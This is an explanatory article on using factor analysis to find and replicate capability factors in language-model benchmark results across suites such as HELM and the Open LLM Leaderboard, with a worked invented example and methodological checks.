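# Replicating the capability factors of language models across benchmark suites

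## What capability factors are and what it means to replicate them

Capability factors are hypothetical abilities that researchers infer from the test results of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These tests are called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, on anything from school mathematics to summarising the news. A benchmark suite, such as HELM or the Open LLM Leaderboard, is a collection of benchmarks run on many models under one protocol. The results form a score table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on others. Researchers use factor analysis, a family of statistical methods from psychology, to try to explain this pattern with a few unobserved variables, called factors.

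Several groups have applied the method to language models since 2023, reporting between one and eight factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks they chose and kept eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. These results may describe the same capabilities at different levels of detail, or they may describe different things. Finding out requires replication, a word that covers several distinct claims here.

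### A first factor from a small score table

Suppose we test five models, A to E, on four benchmarks. The models and their scores (percentages of correct answers) are invented, and every figure in this example comes from them.

| Model | Arithmetic | Logic | Reading | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| B | 40 | 33 | 67 | 38 |
| C | 50 | 34 | 58 | 71 |
| D | 60 | 46 | 50 | 46 |
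| E | 70 | 70 | 82 | 71 |

Model E has the top score in every column, though it ties for first on trivia. The order of the other models varies by column. Model B, for example, is second on reading and last on trivia. The correlations between the columns are as follows.

| | Logic | Reading | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Logic | | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Reading | | | 0.43 |

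All six correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all or nearly all tests correlate positively with one another, a positive manifold. Each benchmark also correlates most strongly with arithmetic and most weakly with trivia.

We would expect this pattern if every benchmark depended, each to its own degree, on a single quantity, called a factor. If we assign 0.90 to arithmetic, 0.81 to logic, 0.71 to reading and 0.60 to trivia, the product of any two of these numbers is within about 0.01 of the correlation between the two benchmarks. For logic and reading, for example, the product is 0.81 × 0.71, or about 0.58. The four numbers are called loadings, and they measure how strongly each benchmark depends on the factor. When there is only one factor, a loading is also the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The factor here is a general factor because all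 four loadings are positive.

The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance (the spread of its scores across models) that the factor accounts for. That is about 80% for arithmetic and 36% for trivia. The average over the four benchmarks, 58%, is the variance explained by the factor. This figure covers only differences between the models in the table. A skill that all five models had equally would not affect any correlation, so factor analysis could not detect it.

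Each model also has a factor score, its estimated position on the factor. A standard regression estimate gives −0.96 for A, −0.60 for B, −0.11 for C, 0.18 for D and 1.49 for E, on a scale where 0 is the average model and the factor has a standard deviation of 1. D has a higher factor score than C, even though C has the higher plain average (53.25 against 50.5). The factor score gives the most weight to arithmetic and logic, where D does better than C, and less to reading and trivia, where C does better.

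(Nobody should run a real factor analysis on five models, since chance alone could produce correlations of this size. The table is small so that a reader can check the arithmetic.)

### The factor model, and how principal components differ from it

The general form of the model is x = Lf + e. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets it out for benchmark data:

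- x is the list of one model's scores on the p benchmarks, usually standardised so that each benchmark has mean 0 and standard deviation 1;
- f is the list of that model's k factor scores, with k smaller than p;
- L is the table of loadings, with p rows and k columns;
- e is a list of p errors, one for each benchmark.

In the invented table, p is 4 and k is 1. Model D's standardised trivia score is −0.59. The prediction from its factor score is 0.60 × 0.18, or 0.11, so the error is −0.70, which means D is much worse at trivia than its general standing would suggest. The error term covers anything specific to one benchmark, such as a skill that no other benchmark in the suite requires, an awkward answer format, mislabelled answers or luck.

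The model assumes that the errors are unrelated to the factors and to each other. If the factors are also uncorrelated, the table of correlations R must equal LLᵀ + Ψ. LLᵀ is the multiplication from the example, summed over all the factors. Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the benchmarks' uniquenesses, the variance each shares with no other benchmark, which is 0.64 for trivia. Many loading tables L fit the same correlations equally well, and an analyst picks one of them by rotation. If the rotation lets the factors correlate, the loadings become regression weights and can exceed 1, as a few do in the HELM analysis by Burnell and colleagues.

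Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, and papers on language models often call it by that name. A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores themselves, with weights chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. It has no error term e, so, as Kearns puts it, a researcher who reads components as common factors has assumed that all variance is shared and that no benchmark has errors of its own.

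In the invented table, the first component explains 68% of the variance, compared with 58% for the factor. Trivia's loading is 0.73 on the component and 0.60 on the factor. The component loadings imply a correlation of 0.58 between reading and trivia, but the actual correlation is 0.43. The component scores also rank C above D, reversing their order on the factor scores.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much this matters on real data. Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009), in *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, review earlier comparisons in which components and factors gave nearly the same general factor. In their own data, from 1,409 young adults, the choice of method changed the loadings considerably when principal components were among the methods compared, but negligibly otherwise. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, repeated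 the study with a more varied set of tests and was more critical, judging general factors from small test batteries too inaccurate for theoretical work, especially when they are principal components.

The two methods can give very different results for language models. Maimon and colleagues applied both to their table of 60 models and 44 tasks. They compared components with factors using the congruence coefficient, a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two columns of loadings are proportional, and found values from 0.29 to 0.93. The model rankings from the two methods correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. Two teams with identical data could therefore fail to replicate each other's results because one left out the error term.

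Maimon and colleagues prefer factors, partly because their average factor score agrees with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Across 13 models, the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.28 for the average component score. This is weak support, because a plain average of the task scores correlated better than either, at about 0.86. The better argument for factors is that benchmarks have quirks of their own, which a method without an error term counts as capability.

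### Where the method came from

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) found that pupils' ranks in Classics, French, English and mathematics all correlated positively. Their ability to tell musical pitches apart also correlated with the four subjects, with correlations that fell in that order (0.66, 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45). He concluded that the subjects were all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function", which psychologists now call the general factor, or g. Larger data sets soon included pairs of tests that correlated more strongly than a single factor could explain, and in the 1930s Louis Thurstone extended the method to several factors. Later models combined the two ideas in a hierarchy. The best known, which John Carroll published in 1993 after re-analysing more than 460 data sets, has narrow skills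 at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning or memory above them and a general factor at the top. Godfrey Thomson questioned whether g was a real ability. He showed that positive correlations would also appear if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small, independent processes. His objection also applies to language models, because a general factor summarises the correlations between benchmarks without showing what causes them.

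### Four claims that go by the name of replication

A claim that a set of capability factors "replicates" on another benchmark suite may be about the number of factors, their loadings, how models rank on them, or what they can predict. Testing each of these claims requires different data, and one can be true even if another is false.

Agreement on the number of factors is the easiest result to report and the least informative. For example, suite P might have two mathematics tests, two reading tests and two tests of next-word prediction, while suite Q has two mathematics tests, two programming tests and two translation tests. If tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.3 in both suites, the two correlation tables are identical. With equally many models, any rule for choosing the number of factors then gives the same answer for both suites, and the variance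 explained is also the same. If the answer is three, at most one of the three factors, mathematics, can be the same in P and Q. The tables can't confirm even that, because a model that leads on P's mathematics tests may do badly on Q's.

Published results contain a similar coincidence. In their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, which predict a model's performance on new tasks from its existing benchmark scores, Ruan and colleagues kept three principal components. Kearns points out that Burnell and colleagues also found three factors in HELM. But the first of Ruan's components explains about 80% of the variance by itself, whereas the HELM factors explain 33%, 31% and 17%. Ruan's data also include programming tests. The 27 HELM tasks include none, so the HELM factors could not have revealed a programming ability.

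Studies can also find different numbers of factors without contradicting each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variance, and all ten of its benchmarks load on that factor above 0.76. These benchmarks are widely used to measure "intelligence" in language models. HELM has a broader mix, including sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection, so separate factors are more likely to appear.

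A stronger claim is that benchmarks which occur in both suites have the same loadings in both. Psychologists have a design for testing this. In a 1987 study that Floyd and colleagues describe, Robert Thorndike divided 48 US Army Air Forces tests into six batteries of eight and inserted 17 further "probe" tests into each battery, one at a time. The probes' loadings on the general factor mostly did not depend on the other tests in the battery, and the median correlation between their loadings in different batteries was 0.85. The lowest correlation was 0.52, though, so the other tests had some effect.

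For language models, the benchmarks that HELM shares with the collection of Maimon and colleagues allow a rough check. XSUM and CNN/DailyMail (summaries of news articles) and QuAC (questions about a passage, asked in conversation) load on the comprehension factor in HELM, at 0.91, 0.85 and 0.60. In the other collection they load on a factor for reading and summarising documents, at 0.86, 0.81 and 0.80. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBQ, a test for social bias, both have loadings of about 1 on HELM's reasoning factor. In the other collection they load mainly on different factors, BBQ on fine-grained entailment and bias (0.73) and GSM8K on specialist knowledge (0.46) and precision (0.39). Some of this difference may come from the methods, since Burnell and colleagues kept three factors and let them correlate, while Maimon and colleagues kept eight and did not let them correlate.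 Still, it looks as if the reading factor replicates in this sense and the reasoning factor does not.

The claim about ordering is that the factors from both suites rank the models in the same way. To test it, the suites must be run on the same models but need not share benchmarks. This also has a precedent in psychology. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, extracted a general factor from each of five test batteries that the same 500 Dutch seamen had taken. These factors correlated at 0.95 or higher, except with the factor from one narrow battery of four matrix puzzles, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. A person's standing on g therefore hardly depended on which of the broader batteries was used. Similar agreement for language models would be impressive, but it would not prove that the suites measure the same ability, because both rankings could reflect something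 else about the models, such as their size.

Predictive use is the most practical of the four. A set of factors replicates in this sense if scores on them predict results on benchmarks that weren't used to extract them, and if factors from another suite predict those results about as well. Ruan and colleagues built their components for this purpose. Kearns found that capability estimates that allow for model size and measurement error predicted unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than those components did. Maimon and colleagues used a related test that is easier to pass. They ran 12 of their 44 tasks on models held out of the analysis and reconstructed the scores on the other 32 with a low average error, but the loadings for those 32 tasks came from the same collection. This result supports the eight factors as a summary of the 44 tasks, but it doesn't show how well they would predict scores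 on tasks from other suites.

Good prediction does not identify the factors either, because rotating them changes their loadings and names without changing what they can jointly predict. Two teams might forecast a new benchmark equally well, one using the factors "reasoning" and "knowledge" and the other using two different mixtures of both.

### Why agreement between suites matters

Spearman expected his result to be "reproducible in all times, places, and manners", whatever tests an investigator chose. The hope behind capability factors is much the same. If reasoning is a property of a model, the model should have it whether or not anyone has run HELM, and another sensible collection of reasoning tests should also detect it.

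A factor that appears in only one collection may be a product of that collection. The simplest way to create such a factor is to include near-duplicate tests. If two more trivia quizzes with much the same questions were added to the invented suite, the three quizzes would correlate with one another more than the general factor can explain, and the analysis would tend to produce a trivia factor because of which tests were included. Carroll made the same point about human tests, writing that a general factor is "colored" or "flavored" by its ingredients. Major found an example in the work of Floyd and colleagues, whose batteries drew 43% of their tests from verbal knowledge, reading and writing. The probe test of verbal comprehension had the highest average loading on the general factor of all the probes, and in numerous cases its loading reached 1 or more, as though verbal comprehension and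 general intelligence were the same thing.

HELM's language-modelling factor raises the same doubt. Three of the benchmarks that define it, with loadings between 0.88 and 1.00, are collections of text (international English, tweets and a large mixed corpus) scored by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They may share a factor because prediction is a distinct capability, or because they share a scoring method that few other tasks in the suite use. BLiMP, a grammar test, also loads on the factor at 0.80, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. HELM's scores alone cannot settle which explanation is right, but a second suite that tested the same skill with a different kind of score could.

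## Choosing benchmark suites that can test each other

Neither the Open LLM Leaderboard nor the observational-scaling dataset scores next-word prediction, so neither can show whether HELM's language-modelling factor is a capability or a product of the scoring method. Before extracting any factors, an analyst can work out what two suites can test about each other by checking which benchmarks and models they share.

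### What each suite contains

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM in November 2022. Before then, developers chose their own tests, and Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 tasks, nearly all in English, and gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. Burnell and colleagues started with 34 tasks from a later release of the results and dropped seven that had missing scores, lacked a clear cognitive basis or nearly duplicated another task.

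*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller successor released in December 2023, kept some of the question-answering and mathematics tasks and added medicine, law and translation. It dropped next-word prediction because many developers no longer let outsiders see the probabilities their models assign to words.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Version 1 had six benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,260 rows of version 1 results. In June 2024, version 2 replaced all six benchmarks with BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition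 problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories), IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder revision of MMLU). According to Kearns, version 2 had results for 4,576 models when it closed.

Kearns's study and a 2024 factor analysis by Ilić and Gignac both name the Open LLM Leaderboard as their source, but they have no benchmark in common. Ilić and Gignac took their data on 8 March 2024, three months before version 2 opened, and Kearns took his from version 2. The change of version is easy to miss, and Kearns describes the earlier study as using the same sample of models as his own.

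Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compiled the observational-scaling dataset for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. It includes scores for 77 base models, which are pretrained models not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. The scores cover the six benchmarks in version 1 of the leaderboard, mainly using the leaderboard's own results, plus HumanEval (programming) and XWinograd (pronouns in several languages). A second table covers instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of the scores for those closed models come from their developers' documents, so they don't follow one protocol.

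In 2023, David Ilić reported a dominant single factor on both the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018. GLUE is two years older than GPT-3, the oldest model family that Burnell and colleagues analysed, and is a poor guide to current models.

The main sources for those are Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models as they come out. Both publish an index that merges many benchmarks into one number, but a factor analysis requires the separate scores behind the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index built from 39 benchmarks, including advanced mathematics, software engineering and operating a computer. Epoch's component analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

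### What retired suites can say about today's models

Most of these suites have stopped growing. Ruan and colleagues took their leaderboard scores in May 2024, and the archive of version 1 dates from June 2024. Version 2 stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Its creators said that models were improving at reasoning and agentic work (carrying out multi-step tasks with tools), which its six benchmarks did not assess. HELM lasted longest, but its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards after 1 June 2026.

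A factor that appeared in all of these suites would therefore be well supported for models released up to early 2025, although the oldest HELM data only covers models up to early 2023. The difference matters because those early models were weak at some tasks that now seem basic. In HELM's original run, only two models scored above 16% on GSM8K, and only three scored above 40% on the bias test BBQ. HELM's reasoning factor, which loads heavily on both, describes a population in which hardly any model could do school mathematics. It may not distinguish between models when nearly all of them can.

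Once a results table is retired, two analysts can be sure of working from the same numbers. But gaps in an old table are harder to fill, because developers withdraw closed models and nobody outside the company can then run them again. Evidence about current models has to come from tables that are still growing, such as Epoch AI's. It lists models from 2026, including the closed GPT-5.4 Pro and the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

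### Where the suites overlap

The counts in the table below come from matching the published lists of benchmarks and models; the papers do not give them. "HELM" means the 27 tasks and 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed.

| Pair of suites | Shared benchmarks | Shared models | Shared evaluation software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM and Open LLM version 1 | MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, GSM8K | At most 5 | None |
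| HELM and observational-scaling | MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, GSM8K | 4 (BLOOM, OPT-66B, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX) | None |
| HELM and Open LLM version 2 | MATH | At most 5 | None |
| HELM Lite and observational-scaling | MMLU, GSM8K | 10 | None |
| Open LLM version 1 and observational-scaling | All six of version 1 | Most of the 77 | Evaluation Harness |
| Open LLM versions 1 and 2 | None | Open models only; not counted | Evaluation Harness |

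(The Evaluation Harness is an open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI. HELM has its own software. "At most 5" reflects the fact that only five of the 29 HELM models are openly available, the fifth being OPT-175B.)

Version 1 and the observational-scaling dataset have the most in common but are the least useful pair. They agree on six columns largely because one was copied from the other, so if the leaderboard gave a model the wrong GSM8K score, the same mistake is probably in both tables. Finding similar factors in both would usefully show that the result holds with different models and two added benchmarks, but it would be weak evidence that the same capabilities appear in independent suites.

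HELM is much more independent, but it shares only four models with the observational-scaling dataset. With four models, two sets of factor scores must correlate at 0.95 or more to pass a conventional 5% significance test. These four are also too alike. In the observational-scaling table, they score between 25.0% and 30.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In HELM, Liang and colleagues found that these four and OPT-175B were consistently the five best models at predicting raw text. A comparison based on them would give almost no evidence about how the suites rank models in general.

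HELM Lite does better here. Its ten shared models include members of the Llama, Falcon, Mistral and Yi families, and their MMLU scores range from 28% to 76%. The correlation needed for significance falls to 0.63, although several of the ten models are closely related and so aren't fully independent observations. But HELM Lite has only two benchmarks in common with the other table, so it is of little use for comparing loadings.

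### Shared benchmarks or shared models

Benchmarks that appear in both suites let an analyst compare factor loadings across them, but each shared benchmark makes the suites less independent. If a developer has trained a model on GSM8K's test questions, for example, the model's score will be too high in any suite that includes GSM8K. The loadings may then agree partly because both analyses use the same inflated score.

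Benchmarks with the same name may not measure the same thing either. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), HELM Lite's MMLU score covers only five of the 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. The original HELM also used five. A model that is unusually weak in chemistry would lose far more on HELM Lite's version than on the full test.

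The format of the question can matter even more. Liang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on HellaSwag in two formats. It scored 79.1% when each possible answer had its own prompt with no worked examples, and 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the answers appeared together in a prompt with five examples. The best format also varied between models. Two suites could therefore report different loadings for HellaSwag because one of them mostly measures whether a model can handle the multiple-choice format.

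Suites with no benchmarks in common avoid these problems, but an analyst can then compare only the models' factor scores, preferably for dozens of shared models of varied ability. Among the existing pairs, the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard come closest to meeting these conditions. Both tested many open models, and an analyst could match the models by name. However, the same organisation ran both versions with the same testing program, so any quirk of that program could affect both rankings.

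A better test would need new runs. HELM's software and tasks are still available, and so are most of the 77 models in the observational-scaling dataset. Running those models on HELM's tasks would give two score tables for the same models, produced by different software, with only four benchmarks in common. The analyst could first remove those four benchmarks from one table to see whether the factor scores still agree, then put them back to compare loadings. This would take a lot of compute, since HELM's original run used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open models alone. A sample of 30 or 40 models from different families would need less compute and still be a large improvement on four models.

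HELM's software supports MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval for newer models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. These are half of version 2's benchmarks, so comparing results from HELM and version 2 could show whether the loadings on these three stay similar when the protocol changes.

### A suite can only reveal what it tests

A factor cannot appear unless several benchmarks depend on it. HELM has three next-word prediction tasks, scored in bits per byte (the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so lower is better). Neither the observational-scaling dataset nor either version of the Open LLM Leaderboard has any such task. If an analysis of those tables finds no language-modelling factor, that does not count as a failure to replicate HELM's.

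Factor analysis can't identify a factor from a single relevant benchmark, because it treats variation that no other benchmark shares as error. Two benchmarks may not be enough to determine the factor's loadings. Suppose two programming tests still correlate at 0.36 after accounting for a general factor. A programming factor unrelated to the general one could have loadings of 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.9 and 0.4, since both pairs multiply to 0.36. A third programming test adds two more correlations, which are enough to determine all three loadings. Three benchmarks per expected factor is therefore a sensible minimum, and more are better because real correlations contain noise.

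By this standard, the observational-scaling dataset could not yield a programming factor, because HumanEval is its only programming test. Ruan and colleagues still describe their third principal component as programming capability, which is possible because a principal component can consist mostly of one benchmark. Factor analysis would probably not find the same capability, but we could not infer from that whether programming is a separate ability.

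The same problem affects languages other than English. HELM tests almost none, the observational-scaling dataset has only XWinograd, and HELM Lite has only translation. Epoch's data include several tests of operating a computer and of understanding images, which the older suites lack, so a comparison with HELM could not confirm or refute a new factor for either skill.

### Checks before any analysis

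- **Open the actual score table.** Ruan and colleagues list eight benchmarks in their text, but the table printed in their paper has seven, without GSM8K, and Kearns also counts seven. An analysis with GSM8K and one without it could give different factors.
- **Match exact model versions.** HELM contains two versions of Cohere's xlarge model, from June and November 2022. Llama 2 exists as a base model and as a chat model, and their scores are not interchangeable.
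- **Compare protocols for each shared benchmark.** This covers the questions used, the number of worked examples, the answer format and the scoring rule. Liang and colleagues warn that HELM Lite penalises correct answers in the wrong format, and they blame this for GPT-4 Turbo ranking below GPT-4.
- **Use scores that don't depend on the other models.** HELM Lite's headline figure is the share of comparisons a model wins, which changes whenever someone adds a model. The accuracy on each task does not.
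- **Make higher mean better in every column.** Bits per byte runs the other way. If an analyst forgets to reverse it, a general factor will seem to have negative loadings on next-word prediction.
- **Look for floors and ceilings.** Ruan and colleagues found that weak models score at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande stop separating strong ones. A benchmark on which all the shared models score about the same cannot contribute to a comparison.
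- **Find out how missing scores were filled in.** Under 1% were missing in the observational-scaling dataset. Epoch AI estimates missing scores from the five most similar models. This assumes that models which are alike on some benchmarks are alike on the rest, which is part of what a factor analysis is supposed to test.
- **Write down which factors each suite could reveal.** For every factor in the first suite, list the benchmarks in the second that should load on it. If there are fewer than three, leave that factor out of the replication test or add benchmarks before starting.

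## Extracting factors and deciding how many to keep

Two analysts can use the same score table and report different numbers of factors, such as one and five. They may have handled missing scores differently, transformed or correlated the columns differently, or used different rotations or rules for choosing the number of factors. Different results from two suites are therefore hard to interpret unless both suites were analyzed the same way.

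### Preparing the scores

The simplest way to handle a missing score is to drop the model. Kearns dropped 181 of the 4,576 models in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, after finding that the missing scores were unrelated to model size, publication date or overall performance. This check is worth making because dropping models can change the population being studied. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used results from Artificial Analysis for 421 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had all twelve scores, because Artificial Analysis had run three of the newer benchmarks on few models. Zhu's factors describe those 96 and may not hold for the other 325.

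*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) replaced each missing score with the benchmark's average. This pulls correlations towards zero, but it made no real difference because only 0.02% of the scores were missing. Another option is to calculate each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for some results, because 58% of the cells in its table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks were empty. It required at least five models per correlation, but with only five, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.99.

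Factor analysis usually starts from correlations, which give every benchmark the same variance. Principal component analysis of unstandardised scores gives more weight to benchmarks with larger variance. In Ilić's data, the standard deviation was 25.5 points on MMLU's marketing questions and 5.6 on college mathematics, so marketing had about 21 times the variance and would have had far more influence on an unstandardised first component. Standardising is safer when comparing suites because the spread of scores depends on which models are in the table, although a small spread may be mostly noise, which standardising would amplify.

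Pearson's correlation, the usual choice, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few extreme models can dominate it. In the HELM analysis by Burnell and colleagues, two OpenAI models score 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, an Anthropic model scores 1.04, and the other 26 models score between −0.60 and 0.61. GSM8K and BBQ correlate at 0.97 in this analysis, which may mostly reflect the gap between the two OpenAI models and the rest. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so outliers affect it less. But it gives full weight to the order of weak models whose scores differ only by luck.

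Accuracy has a related problem, because it can't go above 100% and rarely goes far below the score expected from guessing. Kearns used a logit transform that allows for both limits. Leaving out two constants that don't affect correlations, the formula is

z = ln[(s − c) / (1 − s)]

where s is the score as a fraction and c is the score from guessing. With four answer options, c is 0.25. A rise from 60% to 70% then adds 0.54 to z, while a rise from 30% to 40%, or from 85% to 95%, adds 1.25. The transform stretches the two ends of the scale, where accuracy understates differences in ability.

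Taking the logit of chance-corrected scores also magnifies noise near chance. When chance is 25%, going from 26% to 27% adds 0.71 to the logit, as much as going from 60% to 73%, and a score of 25% or less has no logit. An analyst needs a rule for such scores, such as replacing them with a fixed value slightly above chance, and should leave out benchmarks where many models are guessing. Ilić kept only the tests on which at least 80% of models scored 26% or more, which left 22 of 60 tests.

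These choices can change the main result. In Zhu's data, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variance that the three factors explain together) with ordinary correlations, 91.8% with logits and 94.5% with ranks. Kearns found that a factor model fitted the transformed scores better than the raw ones, so the logit is a reasonable default for accuracy, with ranks as a check. The logit doesn't apply to bits per byte or Elo ratings, which have no guessing level and no maximum of 100%.

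### Components, factors and rotation

Common factor analysis remains the better default, but choosing it over principal component analysis matters less for a dominant first factor than for later ones. Ilić's general factor, for example, correlated at 0.99 with the first principal component.

Ilić and Maimon and colleagues estimated common factors with principal axis factoring, which works better for scores that aren't normally distributed. Burnell and colleagues and Zhu used maximum likelihood, which assumes normality but has standard tests of fit. Zhu also found that the first maximum-likelihood factor could shift slightly between computers with different numerical software, so the software version is worth recording.

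Rotation probably causes more confusion than any of these choices. If all the correlations in a table are positive, the first unrotated principal component must load positively on every benchmark. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem for positive matrices, and it holds whatever caused the correlations. Finding a general first component therefore adds nothing to the finding that all the correlations are positive (a "positive manifold"). Only the component's size and the pattern of its loadings are informative.

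Take suite P from earlier, which has two tests each of mathematics, reading and next-word prediction. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. Three common factors reproduce these correlations exactly, and here are three versions of them:

| Version | Loadings | Correlation between factors | Share of common variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrotated | First factor: 0.68 on all six tests. The other two contrast one kind of test with another | 0 | 58%, 21%, 21% |
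| Orthogonal (varimax) | Each factor: 0.87 on one pair, 0.16 on the other four tests | 0 | 33% each |
| Oblique (oblimin) | Each factor: 0.89 on one pair, 0 on the other four tests | 0.375 | 33% each |

From the first row alone, an analyst would probably report a dominant general factor, and from the third, separate but moderately correlated mathematics, reading and language-modelling abilities. Both reports would be correct. The orthogonal version is the most misleading of the three because it obscures what all six tests share by spreading it across many small loadings. Ilić avoided orthogonal rotation for this reason, and so did Zhu, whose factors correlated at up to 0.72.

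The oblique version also shows how much of the variance is general. If a general factor causes the correlations of 0.375 between the factors, it accounts for 30% of the variance in each test. The first principal component explains 50% because it also includes some of the variance specific to each kind of test.

Rotation accounts for much of the apparent contrast between Burnell and colleagues' largest factor, which explains 33% of the variance, and Ruan and colleagues' first component, which explains 80%. With p benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first principal component must explain at least [1 + (p − 1)r] / p of the variance. HELM's 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, so their first component explains at least 58%. Burnell and colleagues reported a lower figure because they rotated their factors. Ruan and colleagues' 80% is still higher than 58%.

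### Rules for the number of factors

Most of the rules for deciding how many factors to keep use eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of a principal component is the amount of variance the component explains. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. For suite P they are 3.0, 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

Under Kaiser's rule, the analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor explains more variance than a single benchmark does. That gives three factors for suite P. However, random data also produce eigenvalues above 1. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variance. In random data the size of theirs, 60 rows by 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue would usually be above 3 and about 18 would exceed 1. Their sixth factor, social and ethical judgement, has no loading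 above 0.38. A stricter rule would probably have kept fewer than eight factors.

Eigenvalues also have to be on the right scale for Kaiser's rule to mean anything. Krakauer divided 22 models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. The earliest period has three models, a first component with 79% of the variance and a second eigenvalue of 1.24, which passes. But four eigenvalues that add up to 4 leave at most 0.84 for the second. Krakauer's formula seems to divide by the number of models in one step and by one less in another, which makes every eigenvalue 50% too large when there are three models. The corrected value is about 0.83, which fails. (Three models are far too few for either answer to be worth much.)

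A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps the factors that come before the line levels off. This method is quick but subjective. Suite P's eigenvalues drop sharply after the first and again after the third, so one analyst could reasonably keep one factor and another could keep three.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. The analyst generates many random tables with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is above a cutoff, usually the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random value of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below the random value of 1.57, so only one factor is kept.

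The answer depends on how many models there are. For six benchmarks and 30 models, the first two random values are roughly 1.9 and 1.5, so suite P has one factor. For 1,000 models they are about 1.15 and 1.1, and it has three. Something similar happened in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), a study of behavioural traits. Parallel analysis supported three or four factors in tables with 73 to 89 rows, but only one or two in tables with 14 to 18. (The smaller tables also left out some kinds of training run, so size may not be the whole explanation.)

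Parallel analysis also has two versions. One uses the ordinary correlation table, with 1s on the diagonal. The other replaces the 1s with estimated communalities, the share of each benchmark's variance that the common factors explain. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a component version and a factor version to eight safety benchmarks and found two factors with the first and three with the second, so reporting only "parallel analysis" is not enough. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example because it specifies the communality version, the 95th percentile and 500 simulated datasets.

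In the minimum average partial (MAP) method, the analyst removes components one at a time, calculates the average squared correlation between what is left of the benchmarks, and keeps the number of components at which this average is lowest. MAP works badly when each factor has few benchmarks. In suite P, the average is 0.20 before any components are removed, after removing one, and after removing three.

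In the Hull method, the analyst plots each solution's fit against its number of parameters and picks the point after which extra factors improve the fit much less. Burnell and colleagues used this method to choose three factors. Kearns says they used parallel analysis, so anyone repeating their HELM study should follow the original paper.

| Source | Models × benchmarks | Rule | Number of factors |
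| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Hull | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 × 12 | Parallel analysis, Kaiser, scree | 1 |
| | | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |
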